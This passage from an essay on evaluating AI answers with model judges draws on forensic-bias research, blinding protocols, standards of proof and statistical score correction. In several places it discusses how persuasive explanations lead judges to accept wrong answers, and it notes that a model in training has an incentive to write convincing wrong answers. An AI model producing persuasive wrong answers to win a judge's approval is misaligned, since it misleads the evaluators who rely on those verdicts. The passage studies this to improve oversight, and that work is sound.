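Some answers, such as forecasts or interpretations of unpublished data, can't be checked against a reference answer, a test or a reliable source. The judge then has to rely mostly on how often the model has been right on similar questions, because a good explanation adds little further evidence.

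Readers may still be able to check parts of the explanation. The reasoning about the Green Day song put it on the wrong album, which anyone could have looked up without knowing the name of the girl in the video. An error like that shows that the model was guessing about the subject, though it doesn't prove the answer wrong. A correct detail is less useful, since a model may know the album and still invent the girl's name.

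When models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so an evaluator with limited time can send the disputed questions to a person first. But Kohli's nine judges were unanimous and wrong on 29 of the 1,000 items. A person who sees only the disputed questions would miss such errors, so some of the unanimous verdicts need checking too.

If no independent check can settle whether an answer is right, the evaluator can record it as unverified. A Scottish court has to acquit when the evidence lacks corroboration, but an AI evaluation doesn't have to mark every answer "right" or "wrong". If 60 answers out of 100 pass an independent check, 15 fail and 25 can't be checked, the model's accuracy is between 60% and 85%, assuming the checks are sound. Letting a judge who was persuaded by the explanations decide the last 25 would produce a single figure, but much of the uncertainty would remain.

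## Does blinding the judge to the explanation or the answer work?

Blinding protects a judge's first verdict, since an explanation can't influence someone who hasn't read it. It does much less to protect a final verdict given after reading everything. It also helps only judges who can work out a good part of the answer themselves.

### Fingerprint examiners and the Madrid bombing

In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and other experts confirmed the match. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this well-known mistake to mislead five experienced examiners, who had agreed to take an unannounced test within the following year. A colleague asked each examiner to compare two prints and said they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. In fact, the prints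 were a pair that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier in a real criminal case.

Only one examiner called the prints a match again. Three said they didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide. All five had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background story.

Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without a misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five conclusions would change is about 1 in 2,000. Even at 30%, the chance would be only about 3%.

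Five examiners are therefore enough to show that the story had an effect, but not to show how large the effect is in ordinary casework. The story practically contained the answer, and weaker hints seem to have less effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes a study in which examiners heard that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi, and changed 17% of their earlier judgments, which isn't far above 10%.

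In the 2006 experiment, no group re-examined its own prints without being given a story. Two other experts who knew nothing of the context judged all five pairs to be matches, which is the closest the experiment came to a blind comparison. But the researchers used these two experts to confirm that the pairs were suitable, and might have replaced any pair the two did not judge to be a match.

The problem extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. In signal detection terms, some of this bias is a shift in the decision criterion. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of an examiner who unconsciously lowers the threshold for declaring a match after seeing photographs of murder victims.

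Some forensic experts object that context makes their decisions more accurate. In response, the same article cites a statistical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers the threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. That reply is convincing for photographs of victims, which have no bearing on whose print it is, but less so for an AI's explanation, which may contain what the judge needs to find the mistake.

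### Controlling the order

A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually. Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed with colleagues, therefore controls when examiners see information. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print.
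2. The examiner records the distinctive features of the crime-scene print.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner logs any change to the first record, within limits on which changes are allowed.

An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may start looking for its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. After the Madrid error, the FBI moved towards having examiners analyze the crime-scene print first. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that jurors should likewise hear an audio recording before they read the transcript, which would tell them what to listen for.

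Model judges show a similar effect when a cue marks where to look. In one test with photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named, whether or not the answer was right. With the box, the judges rejected 50.3% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, down from 57.5% without it.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. It has experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarises a worksheet that helps laboratories do this.

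These criteria can conflict. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would examine the evidence in an invented child abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Those who preferred to start with the recording thought it was the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's emotions would sway them. An AI evaluator faces a similar choice about the sources a model cites, because they may be good evidence but the model selected them.

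### Experts who changed their first opinion

The evidence that context biases experts is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking makes their final conclusions more accurate. One large experiment suggests that recording a first opinion is not enough. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 people involved in death investigation four cases of death from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but some people received background information that suggested suicide and others received information that suggested homicide. Some gave an opinion on the photographs before seeing the background, and the rest saw the background first.

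The table shows how often the final opinion matched the background information. The percentages come from the published counts and leave out missing responses.

| | Photographs first | Background first |
|---|---|---|
| Background suggested suicide | 68% | 45% |
| Background suggested homicide | 80% | 59% |

People who had recorded an opinion from the photographs alone ended up agreeing with the background more often than people who saw the background first. In the group that saw the photographs and then a background suggesting suicide, homicide opinions fell from 46% to 4% after the background, and suicide opinions rose from 13% to 68%. Whatever people saw last seems to have influenced them most, but the comparison is rough because 40% to 50% of the responses were missing in most cases.

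People may have been right to rely on the background, since investigators often can't tell from a wound alone who fired the gun. The researchers had also altered some of the background material to fit the stories, so the experiment can't show whether people became more or less accurate. It does show that people will readily abandon a recorded opinion. The log shows such changes, but only a rule about which changes count can keep them from affecting the result.

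A first opinion can also be too hard to abandon. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts influenced their final ones. An evaluator should therefore record the first verdict but not treat it as final.

### Three kinds of blinding for AI answers

Evaluators can adapt these ideas by showing the judge the answer without its explanation, having the judge answer the question first, or hiding who produced the answer.

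| Procedure | Bias it removes | Information it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer alone | Readier acceptance because the explanation is coherent | Steps, quotations and contradictions that could expose a mistake |
| Have the judge answer first | The influence of both the answer and the explanation on the first verdict | Help from the AI in solving the problem, until the next stage |
| Hide who produced the answer | Favouring a famous model, the judge's own model or an employer's model | The model's track record |

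Hiding the explanation has been tested the most, because every comparison of bare and explained answers tests it. The results depend on the explanation. Without it, most of Cai and colleagues' judges were just stricter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers far more accurately, and Cohen and colleagues' students did much worse on law school admission questions. Hiding an explanation makes the most sense when it is plausible but the judge can't check it. It makes no sense for a proof or a program, where the text to be hidden is the answer.

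Hiding who wrote an answer addresses a different problem, bias for or against the source. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured their own output, or gave different verdicts depending on the stated source. Otgaar and colleagues describe a similar bias in people. In one experiment, students playing expert witnesses were more likely to find an alleged victim's statement valid when they worked for the prosecution than for the defence. A developer's staff might likewise favour their own company's model over a competitor's.

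The same reasoning applies to confidence scores that come with an answer. In the 2025 facial recognition experiment, random similarity scores swayed people's judgments of which faces matched.

A model's track record, however, is evidence. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer should want to know that the model has been right on 90% of similar questions. But an evaluator measuring the model's accuracy should not use its reputation, because the measurement would then partly repeat what people already believed. Removing the model's name may not be enough to prevent this, since a judge may recognise its style.

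### Telling a model judge to answer first

Cai and colleagues tested a simple version of answering first by adding one sentence to the prompt: "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate." They also tested a warning that the explanation might bias the judge. The table shows the averages for ten judges reading persuasive explanations, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

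| | Answer alone | With explanation | Explanation and answer-first instruction | Explanation and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 40.2% | 24.4% | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 22.5% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| c | −0.50 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.93 |

The paper reports a 13% relative improvement from the answer-first instruction. The rate rose from 24.4% to 27.5%, a gain of 3.1 percentage points, which is about a fifth of what the judges had lost by reading the explanations. With reasoning traces, the instruction raised the rate by 2.7 points.

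The paper also reports that the judges accepted 12% more right answers with the instruction than when they saw answers alone. But they accepted 88.7% of right answers when they saw explanations without the instruction, and 86.7% with it. On average, the instruction made the judges slightly stricter but no better at telling right from wrong. This small effect fits with the results from the fingerprint examiners who were told to ignore the story.

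Individual judges varied widely around these averages. With persuasive explanations, the change in the share of wrong answers rejected ranged from a fall of 0.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to a rise of 10.6 points for Gemma 3-4B. That rise overstates Gemma 3-4B's improvement, because the model also rejected 9.7 points more of the right answers. When Gemma 3-27B read reasoning traces, it rejected fewer wrong answers (28.1%, down from 32.3%) and more right ones (21.4%, up from 9.5%).

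Gemini 3 Flash benefited most clearly. With the instruction to answer first, it rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, while its rejections of right answers barely changed. It was also the best of the ten judges at answering the questions. The instruction also helped Flash-Lite, the second best at answering, tell right answers from wrong ones when it read reasoning traces. Answering first should help most when the judge's own answers are good, though two judges are too few to establish a pattern.

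None of this tests blinding, however, because the judge could not write down an answer before reading the explanation. The explanation was already in the prompt when the judge received the instruction, and the judge could output only the letter of its verdict. A test of blinding would send the question alone, save the judge's answer, and show the AI's answer and explanation in later requests.

### People who decide before they see the advice

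Experiments with people have come closer to testing whether blinding works. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. Three were "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice without much thought. People had to decide before the advice appeared, wait for it, or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Because the main comparison combines the three designs, it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

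In *Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first did not make them slower. Explanations usually have roughly the opposite effect, making people more willing to accept an AI's findings in general.

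A more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), found no statistically significant difference between the two orders. The 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources and no AI. The AI scored about 90% by itself, so it made few mistakes for the clinicians to catch. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether deciding first helps when the AI is often wrong.

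In Cohen and colleagues' smaller experiment with visual puzzles, students also answered before they saw the AI's answer. Every student followed the same order, though, so the experiment can't show whether answering first protected them.

### What the judge's own answer is worth

Having an answer of one's own helps only if it is more likely to match a right answer than a wrong one. Let *a* be the probability that the judge answers correctly, and *s* the probability that a judge who is wrong gives the same wrong answer as the AI. If the judge is equally good on the questions the AI gets right and wrong, then

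P(judge agrees | AI right) = a

P(judge agrees | AI wrong) = (1 − a) × s

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the judge's agreement. The table assumes that judges who are wrong repeat the AI's mistake half the time.

| Questions the judge can answer | Agrees with a right answer | Agrees with a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 |
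| One third | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

For the weakest judge, agreeing with the AI is evidence that the AI's answer is wrong. When a question has only two options, any two wrong answers are the same, so agreement counts in the answer's favour only if the judge is right more than half the time. People judging Kim and colleagues' odd facts would not meet this threshold, because most chose the wrong answer without help. Answering first would have committed them to the mistake before the AI said anything.

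The table probably overstates how well blinding works, because the questions an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too. The 14 judges in Cai and colleagues' main test answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average. A judge that has no idea of the answer can honestly record "I don't know", but then it has nothing to compare with the AI's answer, and the explanation influences it as much as it would have without blinding.

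A judge who starts with the right answer may still give it up. This can be sensible when the judge knows that the AI is right more often on such questions, but it is a problem when the judge defers because the explanation reads well. If Koehler's theory is right, a judge who is following an explanation neglects the alternatives, including the judge's own answer. In Danry and colleagues' study, participants rated each headline before they saw the AI's verdict, but wrong verdicts still changed their beliefs.

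A model judge may be even less likely to keep its first answer, because a separate request won't contain that answer unless the evaluator includes it. Including it may make the model stick to a wrong answer, so an evaluator should test the judge with and without it.

### One answer, from first sight to final verdict

The following protocol adapts sequential unmasking to a single AI answer. It uses the school math problem from Wang's study. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The AI said they drew 31 in total. The judge and its confidence ratings are invented, and nobody has tested this exact protocol.

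| Stage | What the judge sees | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Own answer: 33 (5 + 8 + 20). Confidence: 80% |
| 2 | The AI's answer, 31 | Verdict: reject. Confidence: 80% |
| 3 | The AI's explanation, which gives 5, 8 and 28 pictures | Own answer changed to 41. Reason: Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, not 20. Check: reread the question and added 5, 8 and 28 |
| 4 | Nothing new | Final verdict: reject. Confidence: 99%. Reason: the explanation's total is wrong |
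| 5 | The name of the model | No further changes |

The judge locks each entry before moving on. After stage 2, it can change its answer or verdict only if it names a specific point in the explanation and confirms that point independently, for example by redoing a calculation or opening a source. If the judge's only reason for a change is that the explanation is convincing, the earlier verdict stands and the evaluator sends the answer to another judge.

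In this example, the explanation corrected the judge's misreading of how many pictures Quincy drew. After that correction, the judge might easily have trusted the AI's total too, but having to redo the sum prevented that. If the judge had switched from 41 to 31 because the working looked careful, the log would show a change without a check, and the evaluator would keep the original rejection.

A judge who can't answer at stage 1 writes "I don't know" and gives no verdict at stage 2. The judge may then find something to check in the explanation. If no check settles the matter, the judge records "unverified" as the final entry.

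For a human judge, the evaluator can put each stage on a separate screen that doesn't allow going back. A model judge needs a separate request for each stage. This takes more time or computing than a single verdict, so an evaluator with thousands of answers might use the full protocol only on a random sample. The log then contains verdicts on the same answers from before and after the judge read the explanations. Publishing both sets would let readers see how much of the evaluated model's score depends on its explanations.

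## Can a stricter standard of proof and tests with known errors correct the judge?

A stricter standard of proof makes a judge accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Testing the judge on answers already known to be right or wrong shows how often it makes each kind of mistake. If the test answers resemble the answers being scored, an evaluator can use those error rates to correct a benchmark score, though the judge's individual verdicts stay the same.

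### How sure should a judge be?

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has probability p of being right. Accepting it does harm if it is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and rejecting it does harm if it is right. Accepting has the lower expected cost when p is greater than

cost of accepting a wrong answer / (cost of accepting a wrong answer + cost of rejecting a right one)

The same calculation can express legal standards of proof as numbers. The table applies it to the thresholds that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* suggests for each standard.

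| Accepting a wrong answer does this many times the harm of rejecting a right one | Required probability | Similar legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence, for most civil cases |
| 3 to 4 | 75–80% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 19 | 95% | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Courts don't use these numbers, and some refuse to define reasonable doubt at all. But the approach still has defenders. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) argues that judges should minimise the expected harm from injustice.

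The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the standard of proof, how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones, and how many defendants are guilty. The same threshold can therefore produce any ratio, so a 91% threshold does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

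The invented judge from the opening section had a d′ of 1.35 when it saw explanations. Suppose it now accepts only answers that are at least 91% likely to be right. The table shows its mistakes per thousand answers, assuming it uses the true proportion of right answers and estimates every probability correctly.

| Share of answers that are right | c | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
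|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 | 4 | 424 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 23 | 247 |
| 99% | −1.70 | 8 | 9 |

The judge rejects about a hundred right answers for each wrong one it accepts in the first row, but the ratio falls to about one to one in the last. The bar is low in the last row because an answer has a 99% chance of being right before the judge looks at it. In every row, d′ is 1.35, so only the mix of mistakes changes.

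In the first row, the judge rejects 85% of the right answers. That rate may be acceptable for drug doses if a doctor can check the rejected answers. It would make a benchmark useless, because a model that is right half the time would score 8%.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate, and a coherent explanation can inflate them. Tešić and Hahn's readers gave explanations a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but a language model's explanations may deserve only 1.06. A judge who overrates explanations by this much and requires 91% confidence will accept answers that are only 87% likely to be right. The judge would have to require about 94% confidence to hold answers to the intended 91% standard.

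Accepting only answers rated "definitely correct" would still have let through some of the wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' study. Of the wrong answers that judges had rated "definitely incorrect", 23% were rated "definitely correct" when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 7% when they came with the generic text.

### Telling a judge to be conservative

Courts set the standard of proof in words, which people interpret differently. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite many mock-jury studies and surveys in which laypeople and lawyers disagreed widely about what "reasonable doubt" means. As a result, courts may convict one defendant and acquit another on almost the same facts.

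Model judges also respond unevenly to an instruction to be strict. Cai and colleagues added the sentence "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct" to the prompt for ten judges. The table shows the effect when the judges read persuasive explanations, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
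| Average of ten judges | 24.4% → 30.4% | 11.3% → 14.3% | 0.52 → 0.55 | −0.95 → −0.79 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 25.8% → 48.5% | 9.8% → 24.8% | 0.64 → 0.64 | −0.97 → −0.36 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% → 11.5% | 4.5% → 4.9% | 0.55 → 0.45 | −1.42 → −1.43 |

The average gain of 25% reported in the paper is relative. In absolute terms, the judges rejected six percentage points more of the wrong answers, which reversed a little over a third of the drop caused by reading the explanations. This was still the best result of the five instructions the researchers tried.

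Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 15 points more of the right ones, while its ability to tell them apart (d′) stayed the same. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern for a judge that only becomes stricter. InternVL3.5-8B did slightly worse on both kinds of answer, though a one-point change on 96 wrong answers could easily be chance.

About three quarters of the average gain came from two judges, Gemma 3-12B and the smaller Gemma 3-4B. The other eight gained only two points on average, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge has become stricter just because it was instructed to be.

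An evaluator can ask the judge for a probability and choose the cut-off separately, instead of relying on the wording. But to choose a sensible cut-off, the evaluator has to test the judge and see how many right and wrong answers fall on each side.

### Blind tests in crime laboratories

Courts can seldom test their own verdicts. They rarely learn which defendants were innocent, so they can't tell how often juries convict innocent people. New evidence exposes some wrongful convictions, but nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

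Crime laboratories can test their analysts with prepared samples whose correct results are known. Accredited laboratories must do this regularly, but analysts usually know which samples are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* gives several reasons these tests may overstate analysts' accuracy. The tests can be too easy, the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases, and people may work differently when they know they are being tested.

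The Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, therefore hides tests among its real cases. It began with blood alcohol analysis in 2015 and extended the tests to six disciplines. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the fake cases would look real. The quality division then created samples with known answers. By 2018 it had submitted 973 of them, and analysts had completed 901.

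A good test includes both right and wrong answers. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the laboratory submitted 228 blood samples with alcohol and 89 without between September 2015 and July 2018. Samples without alcohol reveal false alarms, and samples with alcohol reveal misses. A test also needs enough samples of each kind, because even an analyst who made no mistakes on 89 alcohol-free samples could have a false alarm rate of up to about 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

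An evaluator should also count the cases in which a judge declines to answer, because a judge can avoid mistakes by leaving the hard cases undecided. In 51 blind firearms cases up to June 2021, examiners made 570 determinations, and none was unsatisfactory. But they reported an inconclusive result in 40.3% of the comparisons where the bullets or cartridge cases were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns.

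*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that without error rates, nobody can tell how strong forensic evidence is. The same is true of an AI judge's approval. When the invented judge sees explanations, it accepts 89% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Without explanations, it accepts 80% and 30%, a ratio of about 2.7. Its approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when it sees explanations.

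### Planting wrong answers in an AI evaluation

An evaluator can test an AI judge in much the same way:

1. Collect questions like those in the evaluation, with answers that people have established independently.
2. Have the model under evaluation answer them and explain its answers, and keep both right and wrong ones. If it makes too few mistakes, have it write convincing explanations for answers known to be wrong.
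3. Mix these answers with the others, using the same format and the same prompt for the judge.
4. Count how many right answers and how many wrong ones the judge accepts.

The test has to use the same prompt the judge gets in ordinary use, because judges asked to find a mistake, like those in Mittal and Arike's experiment, can be much stricter.

The explanations matter just as much. If the evaluation shows the judge explanations and the test doesn't, the test measures the wrong error rates.

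### Correcting a benchmark score

A benchmark's pass rate, the share of answers the judge accepts, is a mixture of right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it lets through:

pass rate = true accuracy × acceptance of right answers + (1 − true accuracy) × acceptance of wrong answers

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (pass rate − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

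Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

When the invented judge sees explanations, 67% of the answers pass. With error rates measured under the same conditions, the correction gives (0.67 − 0.45) / (0.89 − 0.45), or 50%, which is the true figure. With error rates measured without explanations, the correction gives (0.67 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 74%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 67%.

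Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge's raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For the invented judge with explanations, the dividing line is a true accuracy of about 80%. This judge also understates improvements. If a model's true accuracy rises by ten points and the judge's error rates stay the same, the model's score rises by only 4.4 points.

The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It can help someone compare two models, but it can't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. It also doesn't remove the incentive for a model in training to write convincing wrong answers.

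### How many test answers does it take?

The judge's error rates are estimates, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them because it divides by a small number. With 100 right and 100 wrong test answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the invented judge's corrected score a 95% margin of about 13 points either way, even if the benchmark is very large. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 700 answers of each kind.

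The evaluator can save some work by carefully choosing the mix of right and wrong test answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the margin most. For the invented judge, about 60% of the test answers should be wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. This could well happen with judges that read explanations. With persuasive explanations, the average judge in JUPE's main test accepted 87% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If a judge with these rates graded 200 test answers from a model that is right half the time, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy would have a margin of error of more than 30 points either way. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often,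 its verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero.

A judge that accepts everything is an extreme case of this. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI systems that carry out transactions, points out that a report of no failures sets no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently checked some cases. When a judge does report failures, the correction can suggest how many it missed. If the judge catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%. The study uses a similar calculation only as an illustration, because it did not measure false alarms and it counted types of failure rather than individual failures.

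### When the error rates don't fit

Planted errors may be much easier to catch than natural ones. Cai and colleagues' judges rejected 77% of the wrong answers planted on easy questions when persuasive explanations came with them, but only 30% of the natural wrong answers in the main set. The questions also differed, so planting alone doesn't explain the gap. But an evaluator who applied the error rate from the planted answers to the main set would greatly overestimate its accuracy. The average judge passed about 78% of the main set's answers, and the correction would turn this into an estimated accuracy of 86%, although only 47% of the answers were right.

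Natural mistakes on questions with known answers are therefore better for testing the judge than invented ones. They should also be about as hard to spot as the mistakes in the real evaluation, but this is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what those mistakes are.

Error rates can also differ between tasks. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, it accepted 8% of the wrong answers to factual questions but 54% of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems.

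Changing the model being judged can matter just as much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way with both. But Claude was far more lenient with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning than with Qwen3-8B's. It passed about 70% of DeepSeek's factual answers overall, and correcting that score with the error rates from Qwen3-8B would give an accuracy of 129%. An evaluator would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller change in the error rates could produce a false score that looks reasonable.

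Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers differs between the test and the benchmark, as it commonly does, whereas some rival methods become biased. But the judge's two acceptance rates must be the same in both, and harder questions may change both rates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this correction assumes constant error rates across the whole set. People could check this assumption by labeling a random sample of the full set that includes pairs of every type.

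That check is impossible when people can't tell which answers are right. Lee and colleagues assume they can, and treat human verdicts as the truth. For a problem beyond any expert's ability, an evaluator has no reliable labels for measuring the judge's errors directly. A program may be able to settle some hard questions, such as whether a formal proof is valid, and later events will settle some forecasts. But a judge's error rates on those questions may not apply to a research plan or a diagnosis that nobody can verify.

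In that situation, the evaluator can report how much the result depends on the missing error rate. Suppose the invented judge accepts 45% of wrong answers on questions that people can check, and might accept as many as 60% on harder ones. If it still accepts 89% of right answers and passes 67% of all answers to the harder questions, the true accuracy on those questions could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.
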